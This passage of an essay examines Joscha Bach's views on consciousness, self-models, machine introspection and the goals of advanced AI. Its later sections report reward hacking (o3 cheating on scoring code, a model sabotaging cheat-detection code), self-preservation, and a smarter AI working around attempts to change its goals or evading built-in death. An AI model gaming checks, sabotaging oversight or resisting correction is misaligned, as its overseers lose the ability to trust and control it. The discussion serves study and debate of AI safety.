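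Yet when Rutt asked about bacteria, Bach said the answer depends partly on whether a bacterium can make a self-model and represent what it is like to perceive as a bacterium. The two remarks are consistent only if "self-model" can mean something as minimal as a process that represents its own perceiving. Safron and colleagues suggest that experience may require some self-modeling, but that it could be extremely minimal. Bennett (2026), in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, argues that there is no consciousness like ours without selves. This need not contradict Bach, who could accept that human consciousness usually includes a self while denying that all consciousness must.

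### Fitz's proposed experiment

Fitz proposes looking for self-models in an artificial world where nobody has put them. The world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. A live cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbors are on, and a dead cell turns on if exactly three are. The agents are small transformers. Each observes one region and learns to predict what the cells will do next. If an agent gives probability π to a cell turning on, and the cell does turn on, the agent's error is −log π. Raising π from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the error from about 0.69 to 0.11.

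An agent that could see a cell and its eight neighbors would have little need for other agents, because it could learn the outcome of each of the only 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations. Fitz therefore adds a version in which agents rely on compressed messages from nearby agents instead of observing the neighborhood directly. To predict well, an agent then has to model what the others know. Fitz expects the agents' private codes to converge on a shared language, and a collective self-model to form along with it. He locates consciousness in this communication, which is a more specific claim than Bach's general appeal to coherence.

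He plans to measure four things:

- integration, or how much the parts depend on each other's information;
- reflexivity, the share of predictions that refer to other predictions;
- persistence of internal states over time;
- the effect of updated representations on what the system does next.

The paper outlines a long-term research program, so it provides a design but no findings. One advantage of the design is that the agents would never have read a human description of consciousness, so they couldn't be imitating one. But high scores would be hard to interpret. A stock market might score well on all four measures, since traders forecast each other's forecasts and act on them, yet few people would conclude that the market has experiences.

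### Can a model feel anything?

Bach holds that experience exists only inside a model. "A physical system cannot experience anything", he said in 2021. In his view, neither neurons nor the brain feel anything, but a brain can regulate behavior better if it represents a person who has experiences. It therefore makes up a story about such a person, and the feelings exist in that story.

Bach suggested an exercise to Rutt to make this plausible. After staring into a mirror for half an hour, he said, a person no longer sees a face, only geometry that slowly falls apart. The exercise supports the view that a face is an interpretation, but it is weaker evidence about experience itself, because the person still experiences the geometry.

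The interviewer, Lucas Perry, raised the main objection in 2021, that a brain could contain a complete story about a person in pain without anyone being in pain. Such a brain would be like the philosopher's zombie, which behaves and processes information as we do but has no inner life. *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (Sanyal, 2026) compared how long versions of an artificial agent stayed cautious after a pain-like signal. The version with an emotion-like state coupled to its control had a caution duration of 90, against 5 without it. Sanyal argues that this shows researchers can engineer such signatures, which is a reason to look at mechanisms as well as behavior.

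Bach replied to Perry that the gap between neurons and experience is quite similar to the gap between transistors and software. A computer can run a spreadsheet though no transistor contains one, which shows that a system can have properties none of its parts have. He also described software as a pattern that people project onto transistors, which raises the worry that anyone could project any program onto anything. Fitz reports a standard answer that a system runs a program only if it would also respond correctly to other inputs, as a computer would but a rock would not.

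The comparison doesn't help with Perry's question, though. Being a spreadsheet consists in doing certain things, so someone who knows how the program handles every input has nothing left to ask about whether it is really adding. But they could know everything that a brain's model of pain does and still ask whether it hurts. Bach can answer that this question is confused and that pain also consists in what the model does, but the software analogy can't establish this because it depends on it already being true.

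A related objection is that simulated rain gets nobody wet. Safron and colleagues reply that simulated water could be wet within its simulated world, and that one person's consciousness doesn't make anyone else feel it either. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a simulated feeling to be felt outside the computer, but it leaves open whether anything is felt inside the simulation.

### Language models and their own descriptions

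In 2022 Greenberg pointed out that GPT-3 could process every article ever written about GPT-3 and still not recognize that it was reading about itself. Bach agreed, but added that people are confused about who they are too. He cited the television series *Westworld*, in which robots take themselves for humans because of the memories and desires programmers gave them.

Greenberg's point concerns knowing that a fact is about oneself. A patient with amnesia might read a chart about the man in bed 12 and learn all about his illness without knowing that he is that man. Developers can tell a language model which model it is by stating its name in its instructions. But a model that then answers "I am GPT" may only be repeating those instructions, so a better test would require information that the model has not received from any text.

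Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and colleagues ran such a test in their 2025 paper *Tell Me About Yourself*. They trained language models on examples of a behavior, such as choosing risky options in economic decisions, without describing the behavior. The models trained on risky choices then described themselves as risk-seeking, and a model trained to write insecure code could report that its code was insecure. These models had information about their own dispositions that no training text had stated, which goes beyond what Greenberg imagined. This is still knowledge of a habit and doesn't involve perceiving anything as it happens.

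Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic came closer to that in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also from 2025. Lindsey recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, added it to a model's processing, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. These correct answers depended on an internal state that was not in the text, so imitation of human writing can't fully explain them. But the ability was unreliable, and the experiment didn't test whether introspection makes the model's representations more coherent, as Bach's hypothesis would require.

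In a talk summarized by the Lifeboat Foundation, Bach said that current language models are not conscious but simulate talk about consciousness because their training data is full of it. This partly meets Simmons's (2026) demand, in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, that theories of machine consciousness explain why machines can seem conscious when they are not.

### The driverless car and the cat

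Bach's terms are easier to tell apart in a driverless car than in a system that talks about its feelings. Rutt suggested that Waymo's car is highly intelligent but not conscious, and Bach largely agreed. The car must represent its own position, speed and planned path, so it has at least a minimal self-model. But it shows no sign of understanding what kind of thing it is, so it has little sentience in Bach's sense.

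Bach denies that a self-driving car has consciousness like ours, because engineers train it in batches on recorded data. He said this training makes the car coherent by enforcing the consensus that a brain has to reach by organizing itself. A cat has no such outside help. He thinks coherent behavior would be very hard to hardwire into a cat, so the simplest explanation is that it uses a mechanism much like ours.

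This inference is based on how a system develops, so better driving would not be evidence that a car is conscious. A car that organized its own learning on the road would be a stronger candidate for consciousness, even if it drove worse. The inference is only as strong as the claim that evolution had no easier route.

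## What do the definitions say about the goals of an advanced AI?

Bach's definition of intelligence leaves goals out, so two machines could predict a river's floods equally well even if one tried to protect the valley and the other tried to flood it. This fits the orthogonality thesis of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (one pursued for its own sake). His best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips.

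Yet Bach also thinks that agents which last, and which come to understand what they are, tend toward certain goals. This is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, because Bostrom is describing which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Bach is describing which will be common in the long run. Even if Bach is right that few paperclip maximizers would be around in a thousand years, someone could still build one, and it could do its damage within a week.

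### The persistence argument

Bach made the case for convergence in his 2021 conversation for the Future of Life Institute. Anthony Aguirre had asked whether a high-level AI would have a natural or unavoidable set of incentives. Incentives normally come from a system's surroundings, Aguirre said, but an AI that controlled the whole world would have no other players around it. Bach answered that it would have such incentives only if it stuck around, which it doesn't have to do. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

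1. To act, a system needs commitments about how things should be.
2. It has to make these commitments consistent with each other in a global model.
3. A system without such a model probably doesn't know what it is doing, and systems that understand its delusions will outmodel it.
4. The systems that persist tend to be the ones that act as if they want to persist.

Under Bach's definition, an agent needs commitments, because a system with no preference about the future has no basis for choosing one branch over another.

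The need for consistency follows only partly from the definitions. Suppose a machine runs a reservoir holding 90 units of water, and its goals are to supply a town with 10 units a month through a six-month dry season and to generate electricity. If it sends another 20 units a month through its turbines and out to sea, the reservoir is empty after three months. The two goals are consistent only if the turbines get 5 units a month or less. A machine that compared futures only one month ahead would miss this conflict, yet it would still be an agent in Bach's sense. Bach needs a further premise to get from agency to a global model, namely that whatever an agent leaves out will eventually hurt it.

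Only a rival can outmodel an AI, and an AI that controls the world has no rivals. Aguirre asked about exactly this case. Such an AI could keep a pointless goal for a very long time, until a drought or an asteroid exposed the mistake.

The claim about persistence depends on selection. Say developers release 1,000 careful AIs, each with a 1% chance of failing in any year, and 1,000 careless ones with a 10% chance. After 50 years, about 605 careful and 5 careless machines remain. Nearly all the survivors act as if they want to persist, though no machine has changed its goals. This process needs a population, so it doesn't apply to a single AI. The result also depends on what does the selecting. People currently copy the models they find useful, and a model can spread that way without protecting itself.

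Even if every step holds, the argument mainly shows how an agent would behave. Bostrom also expects almost any capable agent to try to survive, because a machine can't make paperclips once someone switches it off. Bach wants to show more than this, since he thinks an effective agent will identify with something larger that can last. He mentioned civilization, the human species, life on Earth, and intelligence and consciousness. But one of these could last without the others, so an AI that identified with intelligence could let humans die out and still consider its goal achieved.

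### The longest game

In 2023 Bach often expressed the same idea in terms of games. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*, he said that cancer plays a shorter game than the organism, because it usually destroys the body it depends on and dies with it. He wanted people to build agents that play the longest possible game, which is to hold off entropy (disorder) for as long as possible.

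In The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, an interview from the same year, Bach explained why long games favor cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect. Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose two agents each earn 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while an agent that defects alone earns 5. After any defection, the other agent never cooperates again. If q is the chance of another round, an agent can expect to earn 3/(1 − q) points by cooperating throughout and 5 + q/(1 − q) by defecting throughout. Cooperation is at least as good whenever q is one half or more.

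Bach's conclusion that one should basically never defect in an infinite game is too strong, because two agents that always defect also have no reason to change, however long they play. The calculation also depends on the other player being able to retaliate. An AI so powerful that humans couldn't retaliate might earn 5 points in every round by defecting, so a long future wouldn't give it this reason to treat them well.

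By 2026 Bach was emphasizing groups more. He told Rutt that values come from the agents people form together, so a member of a family asks what the family needs as well as what they want from it. Groups then have to justify their purposes to other groups. If they keep looking for better shared purposes, they approach the best agent that everyone could form together, which Bach calls God. Rutt thought this sounded pragmatic, with no fundamental grounding in moral value. Bach replied that the test is how people behave in everyday life, such as whether they harm or help others. But anyone applying this test must already accept that harm is bad, and so would an AI.

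Bach's view of drives has also changed. In 2021 he found it plausible that one drive, minimizing free energy (roughly, avoiding surprise), could in the long run give rise to all the others. In 2026 he told Rutt that this might describe life in the limit, but that an organism's particular needs, body and evolved habits explain much more of its behavior. If so, an AI with different needs and hardware would be less likely to converge on human purposes.

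### Revising one's desires

Bach believes people can revise the desires they start with. In 2021, he gave the example of jealousy, which evolution may favor because jealous individuals leave more offspring, but which mostly makes the jealous person unhappy. He said people who see this can detach themselves from jealousy, and then from other motives one by one. Love and aesthetics are among the last motives they give up, he said, and without those, perception breaks down and the person falls asleep. In his 2022 Clearer Thinking interview, he made a related point about the robots in *Westworld*, who become free by rejecting their programmed desires but then have no direction.

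An agent always needs some desires by which to judge its other desires. In the Inside View interview, Bach said that parents can make themselves want what they should want, such as a child's trip to the dentist. The parent's attitude to the dentist changes to serve an existing wish for the child to be healthy.

A paperclip maximizer could revise its desires in this limited way, for example by coming to like mining iron. Replacing its final goal is harder. If it considered collecting stamps instead, its model might predict a million paperclips with its current goal and none with the new one. It ranks futures by the number of paperclips, so it would keep its current goal. Bostrom expects capable agents to protect their final goals for this reason. Humans, by contrast, have many desires with no fixed order, so a person can set jealousy aside out of love. Today's language models may be closer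 to humans here, since training gives them a mixture of tendencies rather than one explicit goal.

The comparison is only partly reassuring. Bach's reason for giving up jealousy is that it does the individual more harm than good. An AI might reach the same conclusion about a concern for humans that its developers had trained into it.

Bach thinks alignment will fail if researchers treat values as constants. He wants them to look for the function that generates values in response to the world and to the kind of self an agent finds itself with. He said that a barbarian warrior's love of crushing enemies once made sense but has poor prospects today. Circumstances limit which values work, but they don't determine which ones an agent should adopt. In the reservoir example, we can calculate how much electricity the machine can generate while supplying the town, but that calculation doesn't establish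 whether the town matters.

### The Lebowski theorem

An AI that could change anything about itself might alter its reward function instead of doing the task it was given. In a joking 2018 tweet, Bach answered Bostrom's paperclip scenario with the "Lebowski theorem", named after the idle hero of *The Big Lebowski*. According to *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, the theorem holds that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task "harder than hacking its reward function".

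Suppose a machine earns a point for every paperclip a counter registers. It could build a factory, which takes years, or set the counter to its maximum, which takes a minute. If the machine ranks futures by the counter's reading, it will change the counter. If it ranks them by the number of paperclips, it will build the factory, because its model predicts that changing the counter will add no paperclips. Bach's definition of an agent allows for either machine, but the theorem applies only to the first, whose goal is the reward itself.

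*The Lebowski Theorem*, an essay named after the joke, seriously argues that the most likely failure of an advanced AI is not catastrophic. Such an AI would find it easier to bribe someone to change its code, for example, than to kill everyone. But a machine whose counter is full may still have reason to act, because people could reset the counter or cut the power. If it cares about future readings, it will guard the counter, possibly against people. Otherwise, it will sit idle until it breaks, and by Bach's own persistence argument, few such machines will last.

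Current models do take shortcuts of this kind, though they don't become idle afterwards. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks where it could see the scoring code. It cheated in under 1% of attempts at a larger set of tasks, where it usually couldn't see all of the scoring code. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a faster program but instead found the answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned that. This supports Bach's idea that a capable system will take the easier route when it sees one. But o3 received no reward during these tests, so they are stronger evidence of a habit from training than of a desire for reward.

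In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that such habits can have wider effects. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. Once it learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways it had not been trained to. In 12% of trials, it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared. Reward hacking can therefore come with active interference, the opposite of what the harmless version of the theorem predicts.

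### Can people align something smarter than themselves?

In 2021 Bach said that if a system is smarter than us and isn't already aligned with us, we probably can't align it in the long run. His definitions suggest why, since a better modeler can foresee attempts to change its goals and work around them if it prefers to keep those goals. This makes its initial goals very important. But if advanced agents revise their desires as they come to understand themselves, good initial goals may not last. For the AI to stay aligned, its interests would have to agree with ours even after it had thought them through.

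In 2023, Bach proposed building AI that can align itself because it shares purposes with us. He objected to training that relies only on reward and punishment, which he compared to teaching people to fear penalties without understanding why anything is wrong. He called research on shared purposes the most important work in AI safety and said it wasn't happening. He would start with something small, perhaps a cat-like AI, under safety protocols like those in biotechnology. One practical difficulty is that an AI that foresees how people will test it could imitate shared purposes without having them.

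### One AI or many

Aguirre also asked whether Bach would choose a future with one, several or many advanced AIs. Bach saw a possible benefit in several, because each could be mortal. He said a ruler's mistakes tend to end with the ruler, citing Stalin and the Mongols, who stopped to reconsider when a khan died. Institutions don't die, so they drift away from their purpose and follow their own incentives. He described the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a kind of general AI with humans in the loop. If there were several AIs, people could build a time limit into each one and decide what should replace it.

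Humans need each other because they live briefly, have small brains and can't be everywhere at once. Bach saw no obvious reason for an AI without these limits to want competitors. Minds like ours, which can't scale up, would benefit from several limited AIs that compete with each other and that we can turn off without everything breaking down.

Aguirre objected that competition would push the AIs to enhance themselves. Bach pointed to the chipmakers AMD and Intel, and imagined two FDAs competing under central oversight. Aguirre replied that this was managed competition, and that rivalry between the highest powers was much less clearly good. When Bach said the Cold War had been great for central Europe, Aguirre replied that this was true only because it hadn't led to a nuclear or land war.

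Aguirre's position is stronger here, and Bach's persistence argument supports it. If selection favors systems that act as if they want to persist, it will favor any AI that finds a way to avoid its death. Mortal AIs would be safer only if someone remained powerful enough to enforce their deaths.

### Whose preferences count?

Bach and Aguirre's sharpest disagreement began when Bach asked whether there was an optimal number of trees on Earth. Aguirre answered that many systems have preferences about this, that they won't all agree, and that nobody has solved the problem of combining those preferences. The parliament whose majorities preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A illustrates his point.

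Bach replied that the answer doesn't ultimately depend on preferences. He considers preferences instrumental to complexity, by which he meant how much life the planet can support and how much negentropy, or usable order, that life can harvest. But adopting this standard is itself a preference, and Aguirre didn't share it. Aguirre had already said that a gigantic ball of plankton in space wouldn't impress him much, and that he cared more about information structures built on other information structures.

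Aguirre added that we don't have to listen to evolution. Bach agreed, but said that ignoring it would probably limit our ability to stay. That gives no reason to listen to evolution to anyone who would accept a shorter future for the sake of something else. Bach also conceded that a species can make a suboptimal choice and try to prevent everyone else from making a better one. If that can work, coordination can hold selection back, at least for a while.

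### The debate with Leahy and Bach's present view

The AI safety researcher Connor Leahy puts more faith in coordination. He debated Bach in June 2023, according to the summary accompanying MLST's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy on AI risk* (2023). Leahy argued that the default outcome is probably bad, but that humanity could build beneficial AI with enough time and effort, guided by values that most people endorse. Bach considered global control of AI unrealistic. He also argued that individuals determine their own values, so nobody can formally specify "human values" for everyone. But Leahy doesn't need a complete specification, because people who disagree about almost everything else can agree that they don't want an AI to kill them.

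In the debate, Leahy told Bach that he would die if nobody did the work of aligning AI. Bach later answered in the Inside View interview that he expected to die within about 30 years anyway. This misses the point, because people normally die while others live on. His analogy with photosynthesis was a better reply. Photosynthesis displaced many early microbes, but there would be no animals without it, so a microbe that delayed it would have held back all complex life. The interviewer responded that no microbe should press a button with a 90% chance of killing everyone. Their disagreement is then mostly about the odds, but Bach gave no figure when the interviewer asked about the chance of doom within a century.

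Bach does acknowledge serious dangers. In 2021 he asked whether machines might do better to sterilize the planet and put solar cells everywhere, and said he didn't know. He compared AI to a golem that might keep following its program until it was too late to stop it, and he couldn't solve that problem. In 2023 he expected "stupid AI" to come first, and said people might struggle to stop it if they gave it the wrong script. He thought it possible but not very likely that an advanced AI would deliberately wipe out humanity.

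His recent statements emphasize the danger of delay more. Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach* reported in June 2025 that he was much more afraid of not building AI than of building it. He considered climate change, supervolcanoes and humanity's inability to stay "aligned with survival" more likely than AI to destroy us. Before his institute's first conference in May 2026, he said on The Vance Crowe Podcast's *Joscha Bach on AI, Religious War, and Cyber Animism* that people shouldn't be afraid of AI. According to the episode's description, he argued that AI creates more jobs than it removes and gives anyone access to expertise for $20 a month. These reasons to welcome today's products have little bearing on what goals a more independent successor would have. Alchemist Accelerator's undated event report, *Are Machines Already Conscious?*,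 attributes to him a different worry, that humans will lose their agency to systems that aren't conscious.

Whether delaying advanced AI is the greater danger depends on which hazards are largest. If natural disasters had a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending humanity, a 50-year delay would add about 0.005 percentage points of risk, and it would be worthwhile if it made AI safer by more than that. If humanity's own conduct carried a 10% chance per century, the same delay would add about 5 percentage points. Bach's case for speed therefore relies heavily on his comparison of humanity to swarming locusts, which devour what they depend on because none can stop the others. But people who can't coordinate to save their own food supply would also find it hard to build AI carefully.
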